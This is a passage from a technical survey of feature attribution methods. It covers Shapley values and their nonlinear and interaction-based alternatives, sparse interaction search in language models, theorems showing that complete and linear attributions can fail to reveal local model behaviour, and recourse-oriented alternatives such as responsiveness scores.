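Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, show that the loss affects rankings too. They consider someone who adds features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and wants the output to rise as early as possible. Their score for a ranking is the sum of the outputs after one feature, two features, and so on. With only two features, the Shapley ranking is always the best one, because $\phi_1 - \phi_2$ equals $v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$. With three it can fail. Compare these two models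 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros:

$$3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(5x_1,\, 4x_2) + x_3.$$

Both models have Shapley values of 3, 2 and 1 for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. For the linear model, the best order for adding the features is $x_1, x_2, x_3$. In the other model, $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is present, so that order gives outputs of 5, 5 and 6, while adding $x_3$ second gives 5, 6 and 6.

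Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. For three or more features, they divide the possible rankings into at least two groups and show that any value function can be altered, without changing its Shapley values, so that its best rankings all fall in any chosen group. By random search, they also found two value functions on four features for which the Shapley ranking is the best possible, but for their sum it is the worst possible.

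They blame linearity, and propose methods without it. These methods still look for the additive function that best fits the model's outputs on all sets of features, but they measure the misfit differently:

$$\min_{b,\,\phi}\; \sum_{S} \Bigl|\,v(S) - b - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\,\Bigr|^p.$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary least squares, and the result is linear. A larger $p$ puts more weight on the sets where the fit is worst. Li and colleagues compared five values of $p$ and one related method with 11 linear methods, including the Shapley value, on 12 tabular datasets, using models made of five decision trees. No method was best on every dataset, but the best nonlinear method beat the best linear one on 10 of the 12. The improvement was 40 percent on a dataset of printed letters, 5 to 11 percent on three others, and less than 2 percent on the remaining six.

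Nonlinear methods may therefore be worth trying for rankings, at least for small tree models. But they still return one number per feature, so they don't solve the underlying problem. For $\max(5x_1, 4x_2) + x_3$, all six give the same values as the Shapley value (3, 2 and 1), so they also rank the redundant feature second.

### Shapley residuals

Another approach keeps the Shapley values and adds a measure of how much they leave out. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) treats each set of features as a corner of a cube, with edges joining sets that differ by one feature. Each edge for feature $i$ is labelled with the change in output from adding that feature, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. If the feature doesn't interact with any others, these changes are all equal.

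To handle the general case, let $\nabla v$ be the list of changes along all the edges, and let $\nabla_i v$ be the same list with every edge that doesn't belong to feature $i$ set to zero. Kumar and colleagues look for the value function $v_i$ whose own changes come closest to $\nabla_i v$ by least squares. The value of $v_i$ for the full set of features is the Shapley value of feature $i$, and the residual is the part that doesn't fit:

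$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i.$$

The residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every set. With two features, its length is half the difference between what the feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. That is 0.5 for the OR model, 0.5 for the AND model and 0 for the average. The length is therefore a reason not to trust the OR and AND attributions, but it can't be used to tell the two models apart. The full residual can, because its entries have opposite signs in the two models, but it has an entry for every edge of the cube.

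Such a warning would help in cases like this one, which Kumar and colleagues made up. A university scores applicants by $g + d - 2gd$, where $g$ is $-1$ for men and 1 for everyone else, and $d$ is 1 or $-1$ depending on the department. It admits anyone with a score above zero. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero, the woman's Shapley values are 0 for both gender and department. Gender adds 1 to her score when the department is unknown and subtracts 1 when it is known, so the two effects cancel. The residuals are not zero, but an auditor who saw only the Shapley values would miss the discrimination.

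The same thing happens in trained models. Kumar and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied. In one case, a light level of 320 raised the expected probability of occupancy from 0.24 to 0.40 when the hour was unknown, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01 when the hour was known to be 10. The Shapley value averages these two changes to −0.04, so light seems to hardly matter. The length of the residual is 0.20.

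A group of features can also have a residual, which helps to locate an interaction. In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each have a nonzero residual, but the pair has a residual of zero, so the two features interact only with each other.

The main drawback is that computing an exact residual requires the model's output for every set of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that practitioners may misunderstand residuals, as they already do Shapley values.

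### Adding interaction terms

Defenders of Shapley values have a more direct reply, which is to report the interactions as well. The Shapley interaction index gives a number to each group of features in much the same way as the Shapley value gives one to each feature. For a pair, it is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\bigr].$$

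The bracket is the effect of adding both features minus the sum of their separate effects, when the features in $T$ are already present. The index averages this over all $T$. With only two features, $T$ must be empty, and the index is −1 for the OR model, 1 for the AND model and 0 for the average.

These numbers can't simply go next to the Shapley values, because the Shapley values already contain a share of every interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg solve this with what they call $n$-Shapley values, a series of explanations of increasing detail. At order 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values. At order 2, each pair gets its own number, $\Delta_{ij}$, and each feature gives back half of the interactions it takes part in:

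$$\phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta_{ij}.$$

For the OR model this gives 1, 1 and −1, which are the Harsanyi dividends, and a reader can use them to work out the output for any set of features. The numbers still add up to the difference between the output and the baseline at every order. At the highest order, every group of features has its own number, its Harsanyi dividend, so the explanation keeps all the information needed to work out the output for every set of features.

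Bordt and von Luxburg also connect this series to generalised additive models, a class of models that statisticians consider interpretable. A generalised additive model of order $k$ has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{|S| \le k} f_S(x_S),$$

so that no term involves more than $k$ features. At order 1, this is a model without interactions, and dependence plots of Shapley values trace out its curves. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the same holds at higher orders. If a model has no interactions among more than $k$ features, explanations of order $k$ recover its terms exactly. With $k = 2$, they would give a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair. The result holds for the marginal value function even when the features are correlated, but for the conditional one it requires independent features.

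This is a substantial answer to the critics, since a collection of local explanations can now describe a whole function with interactions, provided that each interaction involves few features. But the order has to be high enough. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if three features are all present. At order 2, each pair gets 0.5 and each single feature gets −1/6, although no feature or pair changes the output without the rest. With two features present, the numbers add up to 1/6, but the model outputs 0. The order-2 values spread the three-way interaction over pairs and single features, just as Shapley values spread pairwise interactions over single features. Competing indices, such as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, spread the omitted interactions differently. They all give the same values when the order is high enough, so the choice between them only matters when interactions have been left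 out.

High-order explanations are hard to produce in practice. With ten features, an explanation of order 2 has 55 numbers and one of order 3 has 175, out of a possible 1,023. Interactions among many features are also hard to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover a single known interaction from a checkerboard pattern, using up to a million samples to estimate each value of $v$. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but with a reasonable number of samples they could only detect a seven-way one. With too few samples, their estimates included spurious effects for smaller groups of features.

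*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) tries to avoid interaction terms by transforming the outputs. If one feature alone is worth 3, another is worth 4, and the two together are worth 5, the outputs don't add up, but their squares do, because $9 + 16 = 25$. The method learns an increasing transformation of this kind from the data, along with a short list of important features. It keeps one number per feature and explains a model's overall behaviour rather than single predictions. It doesn't work for every model. In the AND model, each feature alone is worth 0 but the two together have a positive value. Any increasing transformation that leaves 0 at 0 preserves this, so the transformed outputs don't add up either.

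### Finding the few interactions that matter

Long texts have too many possible interactions to compute them all. With 100 words, there are about 79 million groups of up to five. Recent methods rely on the observation that language models seem to use very few of these interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word one number assign positive scores to "never" and "fails", though both words are negative. SPEX assigns a positive score to the pair, because the words are positive only together. Masking "never" changes the model's classification from positive to negative.

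SPEX writes the model's output on masked versions of a text as a sum of Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient belongs to a group of words and enters with a plus or a minus sign, depending on whether an even or odd number of those words is masked. In the three small models, the coefficients for single features are identical, and only the coefficient for the pair differs. SPEX then finds the large coefficients without checking every group, in three steps:

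1. It chooses the masks so that the coefficients fall into a limited number of bins, and each measurement gives the sum of one bin. Since most coefficients are close to zero, many bins contain only one that matters.
2. It shifts the masks in a planned way. Each shift either flips the sign of the large coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words are in its group.
3. It reads the group from the pattern of flips, using an error-correcting code of the kind that recovers messages from noisy channels.

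Kang and colleagues randomly mask parts of a text and measure what share of the variation in the model's outputs the explanation accounts for ($R^2$). On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed outputs up to 20 percent better than methods that give one number per feature, and it can handle about 1,000 features. On questions whose answers depend on several sentences from Wikipedia, the interactions it found matched the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary.

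SPEX needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model to explain one output with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using the fact that important interactions are usually nested. If a group of three words matters, the pairs inside it tend to matter too. In two tasks, more than 80 percent of the groups formed by removing one feature from a top interaction were also among the most important. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model on masked inputs and reads the interactions from the trees. It was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than the best additive fit, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew. ProxySPEX still needs many runs, between about 4,000 and 16,000 in the tests for a review of 256 words.

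Butler and colleagues compare their method with an additive fit rather than with SHAP because SHAP did much worse, with an $R^2$ that could fall below zero. A negative $R^2$ means that always guessing the average output would be more accurate. For example, if the OR model is extended to ten features, all present, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. Adding these values predicts an output of 0.5 when five features are present, but the model outputs 1 for every set except the empty one, so $R^2$ is about −280. Shapley values were not designed to predict outputs on random masks, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it confirms that they do this poorly.

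*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, the newest of these estimators. It also reads interactions from trees, and it can correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. Across 54 datasets it was more accurate than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by several orders of magnitude. But the correction becomes unreliable for larger groups. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the largest group size. For groups of three among 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 runs. Without the correction, the method works for over 1,000 features, but it describes the trees, which may differ from the model.

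The evidence so far suggests that a language model's behaviour depends on only a few large interactions. All these methods would work poorly if it depended on many. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found a few strong interactions and a long tail of negligible ones in 11 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions reproduced a model's outputs on all masked inputs with very little error. According to *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), when only $K$ interactions matter, a search for Harsanyi dividends can take a number of steps proportional to $nK \log n$ rather than exponential in $n$. But Kang and colleagues found that this kind of search fails in practice because it amplifies noise, which is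 why SPEX uses Fourier coefficients.

### When the longer account is still short enough

A sparse explanation can still be long. Three percent of all interactions is about 31 terms with ten features, but over 31,000 with twenty. ProxySPEX needs only about 200 coefficients for a film review of at least 256 words, which is fewer numbers than a full list of Shapley values. But the coefficients are much harder to use, because a reader who wants to predict the effect of deleting a few words has to work out the sign of each one and add up all 200. A computer can do this easily, but a program that predicts the model's outputs doesn't by itself help the reader understand the model. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to parse than single attributions.

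People seem to find even one interaction difficult. *EUCA* (2021), which tested a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, reports that only a few participants could correctly read a heat map of how two features jointly affect a prediction. In the user study for *FINCH* (2025), a tool for displaying interactions, all the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning, but they all struggled with the display of interaction effects, though three eventually felt that they understood it. Better displays might help, but these results make it doubtful that many readers could follow dozens of interactions at once.

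The length of an explanation also depends on which kinds of terms it may use. The ten-feature OR model has 1,023 nonzero Harsanyi dividends, one for every group of features, yet the phrase "at least one feature is present" describes it completely. For this reason, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* uses both AND terms, which count when a whole group is present, and OR terms, which count when any member is, so the OR model needs only one term. Bordt and von Luxburg give a more realistic example, a classifier that labels each new case according to the most similar cases in its training data. It had very high-order interactions, but anyone can understand how it works, and a user can check the reason for a decision by looking at the similar cases. A long list of interactions may therefore mean only that interactions are a poor way to describe the model.

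Interaction terms are most helpful when a few small groups of meaningful features account for most of the output. In "never fails", for example, one easily understood term corrects a misleading attribution. Another example is how the effect of blood pressure on mortality changes with age. Even then, the terms describe the model's behavior only on the versions of an input that the value function includes. A complete set of interactions for "Her acting never fails to impress" would predict the model's response to every deletion, but not to "Her acting rarely fails to impress".

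## Whether Shapley values reveal how a model responds near an input

Attributions can mislead even when a model has no interactions between features. If a model has only one feature, for example, its Shapley value may not show whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased a little, which many users want to know. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, attributions from any complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than guessing for questions of this kind.

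### What the theorem says

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees an attribution but can't run the model. The user has to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves within some distance $\delta$ of the input $x$, such as:

- $H_0$: the output falls as feature $j$ increases.
- $H_1$: the output rises as feature $j$ increases.

Other questions fit the same format. To test whether a model relies on a watermark, we could let $H_0$ be that the output stays the same when the watermark changes, and $H_1$ that the output changes too.

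The user also needs a rule $h$ that turns the attribution into a probability of choosing $H_1$. One natural rule is to answer "rising" whenever $\phi_j$ is positive, but the theorem covers every rule, including randomized ones.

Two numbers measure how good a rule is. If $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the sets of models for which $H_0$ and $H_1$ are true, and $\Phi(f)$ is the attribution for model $f$, they are

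$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in F_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Sensitivity is the probability of a correct answer for the rising model on which the rule does worst (strictly, the greatest lower bound over rising models). Specificity is defined the same way for falling models. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "rising" 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two scores also add up to 1 for any other rate of guessing.

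The main result, Theorem 3.3, is that if the attribution method is complete and linear, every rule satisfies

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

So no rule can beat guessing by this measure. Roughly, the theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline distribution must give some probability to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either local behaviour with very different outputs elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces can do this, so ReLU networks can too.

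*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but addresses a different problem. It shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### How distant inputs determine the attribution

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Completeness then leaves the method no choice about the attribution:

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

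The first term is the output at the input, but the second is an average over the whole baseline distribution.

Suppose the baseline is uniform between 0 and 1, the input is 0.5, and the user cares about inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Within that range, one model outputs $t$ for an input of $t$, so it rises, and another outputs $1 - t$, so it falls. Both output 0.5 at the input. Outside the range, each model outputs a constant $c$. (A continuous network needs steep ramps to join the pieces, but they can be so narrow that they hardly affect the average.) The range from 0.4 to 0.6 makes up a fifth of the baseline, and both models average 0.5 there, so both have the attribution

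$$\phi = 0.5 - (0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8c) = 0.4 - 0.8c.$$

| Behaviour near the input | Output elsewhere | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.4 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.4 |
| Rising | 1 | −0.4 |
| Falling | 1 | −0.4 |

The attribution depends only on the models' outputs outside the neighbourhood. Knowing the model's output at the input wouldn't help the user, since it is 0.5 in every row. If the output has no upper or lower limit, any attribution is possible with the right value of $c$. In general, if the baseline falls outside the neighbourhood with probability $p$, raising $c$ by 1 lowers the attribution by $p$. This is why the theorem requires $p > 0$.

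To prove the theorem, suppose a rising model and a falling model have the same attribution $a$. A rule based only on $a$ must output "rising" with the same probability $h(a)$ for both models. Its sensitivity is then at most $h(a)$ and its specificity at most $1 - h(a)$, so their sum is at most 1.

Linearity extends the argument to many features. If both models ignore every feature except $j$, the attribution to $j$ is the same as in a model with one feature, and the other attributions are the same for both models. A user therefore learns no more about which model they have from the whole list than from the attribution to $j$ alone.

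The theorem applies to SHAP in its usual, marginal form. It also covers conditional Shapley values when the features are independent, but not when they are correlated, because a feature's attribution can then depend on other features' parts of the model. In the bank example, the overdraft got credit only because the model used the missed payment. Conditional values do have the other property called linearity, which means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions.

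The attributions can still be correct. In the first two rows of the table, the output really is 0.4 above the baseline average. The theorem shows that every rule fails on some models, but not how common those models are, so it doesn't imply that users will be wrong half the time.

### Why the gradient escapes

The gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Suppose the neighbourhood shrinks to a point, and the user only wants to know whether the slope at the input is positive or negative. The gradient is that slope, so reading its sign gives a sensitivity and specificity of 1. Changes to the model far from the input don't affect the gradient.

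SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions aren't enough to answer even this easier question. The two models above have slopes of 1 and −1 at the input but the same attributions, and the construction works however narrow the range is.

But the gradient is reliable only for very small changes. A function can rise at an input and fall again within the neighbourhood, as the tent map with its million zigzags does. The gradient at the input then mispredicts the effect of a larger change.

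### Wrong signs in ordinary functions

Similar problems arise with much simpler functions than the models in the proof, which jump abruptly at the edge of the neighbourhood and could be dismissed as artificial. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person with $x_2 = 4$. If the second feature is uniform between 2 and 5 in the data, the average of its square is 13, and the feature's Shapley value is $13 - 16 = -3$. If the range is 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is 12. The sign changes even though the person and the model are the same. The slope in $x_2$ is −8 in both cases, so increasing $x_2$ lowers the score in both.

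Bilodeau and colleagues also show that such errors can be frequent. For a simple family of polynomials, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. (Their proof requires the baseline to have a mean of zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result.)

Quadratic functions show how this happens. Let $f(x) = ax^2 + bx$, with a baseline whose mean is 0 and variance is 1. The attribution and the slope are

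$$\phi = a(x^2 - 1) + bx, \qquad f'(x) = 2ax + b.$$

At $x = 1$ the attribution is $b$, while the slope is $2a + b$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the two have opposite signs about 35 percent of the time. At $x = 2$ this falls to about 11 percent. So in this family, the sign of the attribution gives some information about the slope, but how much depends on the input.

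A user who takes the sign of an attribution as the direction of the model's response can be wrong even when the model is linear. For $f(x) = x$, a below-average value gets a negative attribution, although increasing it always raises the output. For example, a low income counts against an applicant because a higher one would help. A user who knows that the model is linear can recover the slope by dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from its average. But the theorem assumes that the user doesn't know what kind of function the model is.

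Integrated Gradients can give an input attributions that visibly depend on how the model behaves far from that input. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) maps the attributions for several functions of two features. For one function, a small structure near the origin leaves long streaks across the map, because the straight paths to many distant inputs pass through it. The paper calls this a shadow effect. Its method, which begins by averaging the model's outputs over a broad region, reduces the shadows but doesn't remove them.

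### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether the problem appears in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, which included tables and images, and used 20 examples to test how well attributions answer questions about recourse and spurious features. On most tasks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as chance. On tables, methods that focus on the area around the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did better. On images, every method was close to chance.

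These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, since nobody designed these networks to defeat SHAP. They also partly support the theorem's explanation for the failure, because local methods had an advantage on some of the tables. But the failure on images must also have another cause. The gradient did no better than SHAP there, and the theorem doesn't predict that failure because the gradient isn't complete. The number of examples is also small, and a different neighbourhood size or question might have changed the results.

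Some evidence suggests that attributions do carry useful information about trained networks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features* (2026) calculated SHAP values for features inside a language model and then removed those features. Across 100 sentences, SHAP values for the individual sentence predicted the direction of the effect better than averaged values did. They also seemed better at identifying the most important features, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence. The result suggests that trained networks are more orderly than the theorem's worst cases. But removing a feature is a large change, and Shapley values are themselves averages of the effects of adding features, so success at this task doesn't show that they can predict the effects of small changes.

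### Many attributions in place of one

In a more theoretical reply, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that SHAP values are enough to answer every question about a class of models if and only if none of the models have interactions. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' argument, which works even for a model with a single feature, and so no interactions, because they consider the attribution at only one input. Enouen and Liu treat SHAP as a function that returns an attribution for every possible input, which is enough to recover a model without interactions, as dependence plots do.

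But this doesn't help SHAP much with questions about the area around an input. To find out whether the output of a one-feature model rises between $x$ and $x + \delta$, the user would compare two attributions:

$$\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x) = f(x + \delta) - f(x).$$

The right-hand side takes only two runs of the model, so computing the Shapley values is unnecessary. When features interact, the comparison can also be misleading. For $f = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0), increasing $x_1$ by $\delta$ changes the output by $\delta x_2$, but the attribution to $x_1$ changes by only half as much, because $x_2$ gets the other half.

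Based on their theorem, Enouen and Liu suggest checking SHAP's explanations by training a model without interactions between features on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original, the explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset, and if not, users should be wary. Enouen and Liu note that additive models, sometimes with interactions between pairs of features, are often accurate enough for tabular data, but they found a large gap in accuracy when classifying photographs of birds. The check is only indirect, because two models can be equally accurate and still respond differently to the same change in an input.

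### Moving the baseline closer

Since the theorem depends on baseline inputs outside the neighbourhood, an obvious remedy is to choose a baseline inside it. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, propose a version of this called Neighbourhood SHAP. It keeps the Shapley formula but gives more weight to reference inputs that are close to $x$. In its simplest form, the weight is

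$$d(x^*, x) = \exp\bigl(-D(x^*, x)^2 / \sigma^2\bigr),$$

where $D$ measures distance and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. When $\sigma$ is very large, the method becomes ordinary SHAP.

Their example of why this matters is a model that outputs $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. When $x_2 = 2$ and both features come from a standard normal distribution, SHAP gives $x_1$ an attribution of 3.75 for every positive value of $x_1$. Inputs near the boundary at $x_1 = 0$ get the same attribution as inputs far above it, though a small decrease in $x_1$ can cause a sudden drop in output only near the boundary. With Neighbourhood SHAP, the attribution shrinks as the input moves away from the boundary.

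LIME's standard version for tabular data has the same problem, despite the word "local" in its name. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain that its weights depend on how many features an altered input shares with the original, not on how far the other features have moved. For the input (1, 1, 1), LIME gives more weight to (1, 1, 10000), which shares two values with it, than to (1, 2, 2), which shares one.

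The choice of neighbourhood can reverse the sign of an attribution. In data on daily bicycle rentals, one day had a temperature of 0.82 on a scale where the median was 0.50. SHAP gave the temperature a positive attribution, but Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative one. Rentals generally increase with temperature (the correlation is 0.47), but among days with temperatures within 0.05 of this one, the correlation is −0.08. The positive attribution reflects the general preference for warm days, while the negative one suggests that this day may have been too hot.

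Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also tested how well the attributions predict the outputs of tree models on altered inputs. For inputs close to the original, attributions computed with small bandwidths predicted the outputs significantly better than those computed with large ones. The benefit was greater in datasets with few features, which the researchers explain by saying that distance is hard to measure meaningfully when there are many features. A local baseline also keeps more of the altered inputs realistic, so the attributions are harder to fool with a model that discriminates only on realistic inputs.

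This remedy largely removes the influence of distant inputs, but the attributions don't always show whether the output will rise or fall as the input increases. For the earlier models that output $t$ and $1 - t$ between 0.4 and 0.6, a baseline that is uniform on that range gives an average output of 0.5, so the attribution at 0.5 is zero for both. Neighbourhood SHAP compares the output at an input with the average output of its neighbours. If the neighbours are evenly spread on either side, the effects of a constant slope cancel out. This is also why the attributions shrink to zero as the bandwidth does.

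A diagram that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use to explain Neighbourhood SHAP illustrates the same limitation. The input is at a local minimum, and its Neighbourhood SHAP value is negative, which correctly indicates that the output is lower there than at nearby inputs. But moving the input in either direction would raise the output, so a user would be wrong to read the negative sign as meaning that the output is falling.

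A single reference on one side of the input works better for this purpose. With a reference of 0.45, the attribution at 0.5 is 0.05 for the rising model and −0.05 for the falling one. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) develops a related method that compares pairs of cases and divides each attribution by the difference between the two values of the feature:

$$\frac{\phi_k}{x_k - x'_k}.$$

For house prices, this ratio is something like a price per extra square foot. In the paper's housing data, the ratios were skewed towards positive values, as one would expect, while the figures from methods that don't use pairs were skewed towards negative values. The ratio is an average rate of change between two houses, so it describes small changes well only if the houses are similar or the model is close to linear between them. If the houses are similar enough, the ratio approximates the gradient.

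### Attributions as advice

People who want to change a decision need a change to their input that is large enough to work and small enough to be possible, and the direction of a slope alone does not give them this. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) defines this requirement precisely. Suppose a user can move at most a distance $\delta$ from their current input and wants to improve the result by at least $\tau$. An attribution method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever some reachable input achieves this improvement, the attributions point in the direction of such an input. If no reachable input does, the method may return anything.

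It also seems reasonable to want a method to be robust, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical advice. Mathematically, this means the attribution must be a continuous function of the input. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any way of measuring improvement from the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

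In their example, the function is $f(x) = x^2$, and a user who can move a distance of 1 wants to increase the output by 0.5. Moving left by 1 changes the output by $1 - 2x$, which is enough if $x \le 0.25$. Moving right is enough if $x \ge -0.25$. To the left of −0.25 only a move to the left works, so the attribution must be negative, and to the right of 0.25 it must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between. A zero attribution doesn't tell the user which way to move, even though either direction would work there.

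Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this result applies to all attribution methods, including the gradient and SmoothGrad, but it is less damaging in some respects. For $x^2$, SmoothGrad returns $2x$, which points in a useful direction everywhere except at zero. A method can always be recourse sensitive if it doesn't have to be robust, for example by pointing to the nearest input with an acceptable result. Two similar people may then get opposite advice, but each person's advice will work. Fokkema and colleagues consider recourse more important than robustness when the two conflict.

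Complete methods can fail much more widely. Suppose a user wants to lower the output of $e^{-x^2}$, which peaks at 0. With a baseline of 0, the Integrated Gradients attribution is $f(x) - 1$, which is negative for every input except 0. A user who reads the negative sign as a direction would therefore always move left. This lowers the output if the input is left of the peak. If the input is right of the peak, moving left raises the output at first, and lowers it overall only if the move ends farther from 0 on the other side.

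The researchers also built a simple checker that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave them all a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave them all a large positive score. Brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly would not have changed the contrast, but darkening only the background would have gotten the picture accepted.

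Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of directions when more than one would work. They also show that the conflict disappears if the acceptable inputs form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The nearest acceptable input is then unique and moves smoothly as the user's input changes. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but most neural networks probably don't.

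### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their theorem that once users have decided exactly what they want to know about the area around an input, they should choose inputs there, run the model on them and look at the results. They say this takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, and report that it can do better than many attribution methods that are more complex.

A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a similar figure. Suppose we want to estimate what share of random changes near an input would raise the output, to within 1 percentage point and with 95 percent confidence. The number of evaluations we need is at most

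$$\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of features. SPEX, the method for finding interactions, needs about as many evaluations to explain a single output with 100 features. A less precise estimate takes far fewer evaluations, about 740 for a margin of 5 percentage points.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) apply this idea to loans. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, and many lenders find these reasons with methods such as SHAP and LIME. Cheon and colleagues instead give each feature a *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to that feature that would lead to approval. Suppose a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. If the model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, the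 number of loans has a score of 2/3. If finding a guarantor would lead to approval, that feature has a score of 1. Age has a score of 0 because the applicant can't change it.

Cheon and colleagues compared these scores with standard explanations, which listed each applicant's top four features. They used a dataset of 5,842 home-equity borrowers and a logistic regression model. Only 41 percent of rejected applicants had a feature that could reverse the decision on its own. Another 36.8 percent needed to change two or more features at once, and for the remaining 22.2 percent no possible change would have worked. A feature that could reverse the decision on its own was missing from 77.3 percent of SHAP's explanations and 92.7 percent of LIME's, partly because most applicants didn't have one. Among the applicants who did, SHAP's explanations included one for just over half and LIME's for fewer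 than a fifth.

On a smaller German dataset, 74.2 percent of rejected applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, but SHAP's explanations didn't include a useful feature for any of them. This was partly because SHAP often highlighted features that people can't change. When the researchers restricted the explanations to changeable features, 34.9 percent included a useful one.

These experiments used logistic regression and tree models, so they don't measure how often SHAP fails on neural networks. But they show that SHAP can give poor advice even when the model is simple. Logistic regression combines its features linearly before converting the result to a probability, so it is always clear which way each feature pushes the decision. It is harder to know which features a person can change and whether the change would be large enough, and SHAP uses neither piece of information.

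Direct queries can also reveal patterns that a single number can't show. One applicant in a third dataset was using 99 percent of their available credit. A tree model would approve them if they reduced this to 66 percent, but not to 55 percent, and would approve them again below about 50 percent. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100 dollars, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 dollars less. To find such cases, Cheon and colleagues tried 500 random changes to each feature. If none of the 500 succeeds, the true success rate is almost certainly below 1 percent. Their score also has a weakness, since an applicant who is told only which features are responsive won't know how far to change them, or in which direction. The lender can get both from the same model runs, and would need to include them in the letter.

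## How simple a model must be before local explanations are informative

How much people can learn from a local explanation depends on what they already know about the model. Someone who knows that a model is linear can work out all its outputs from one output and one gradient, but someone who knows nothing about the model can't use that gradient to predict outputs even for very close inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which Eric Günther, Balázs Szabados and colleagues revised in November 2026, develops this idea into a theory. They conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple, and they prove a version of this for tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues had shown that SHAP can fail on particular questions about nearby inputs. The new results cover any question about a model's outputs on a finite set of new inputs,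 and also apply to gradients.

### What an explanation rules out

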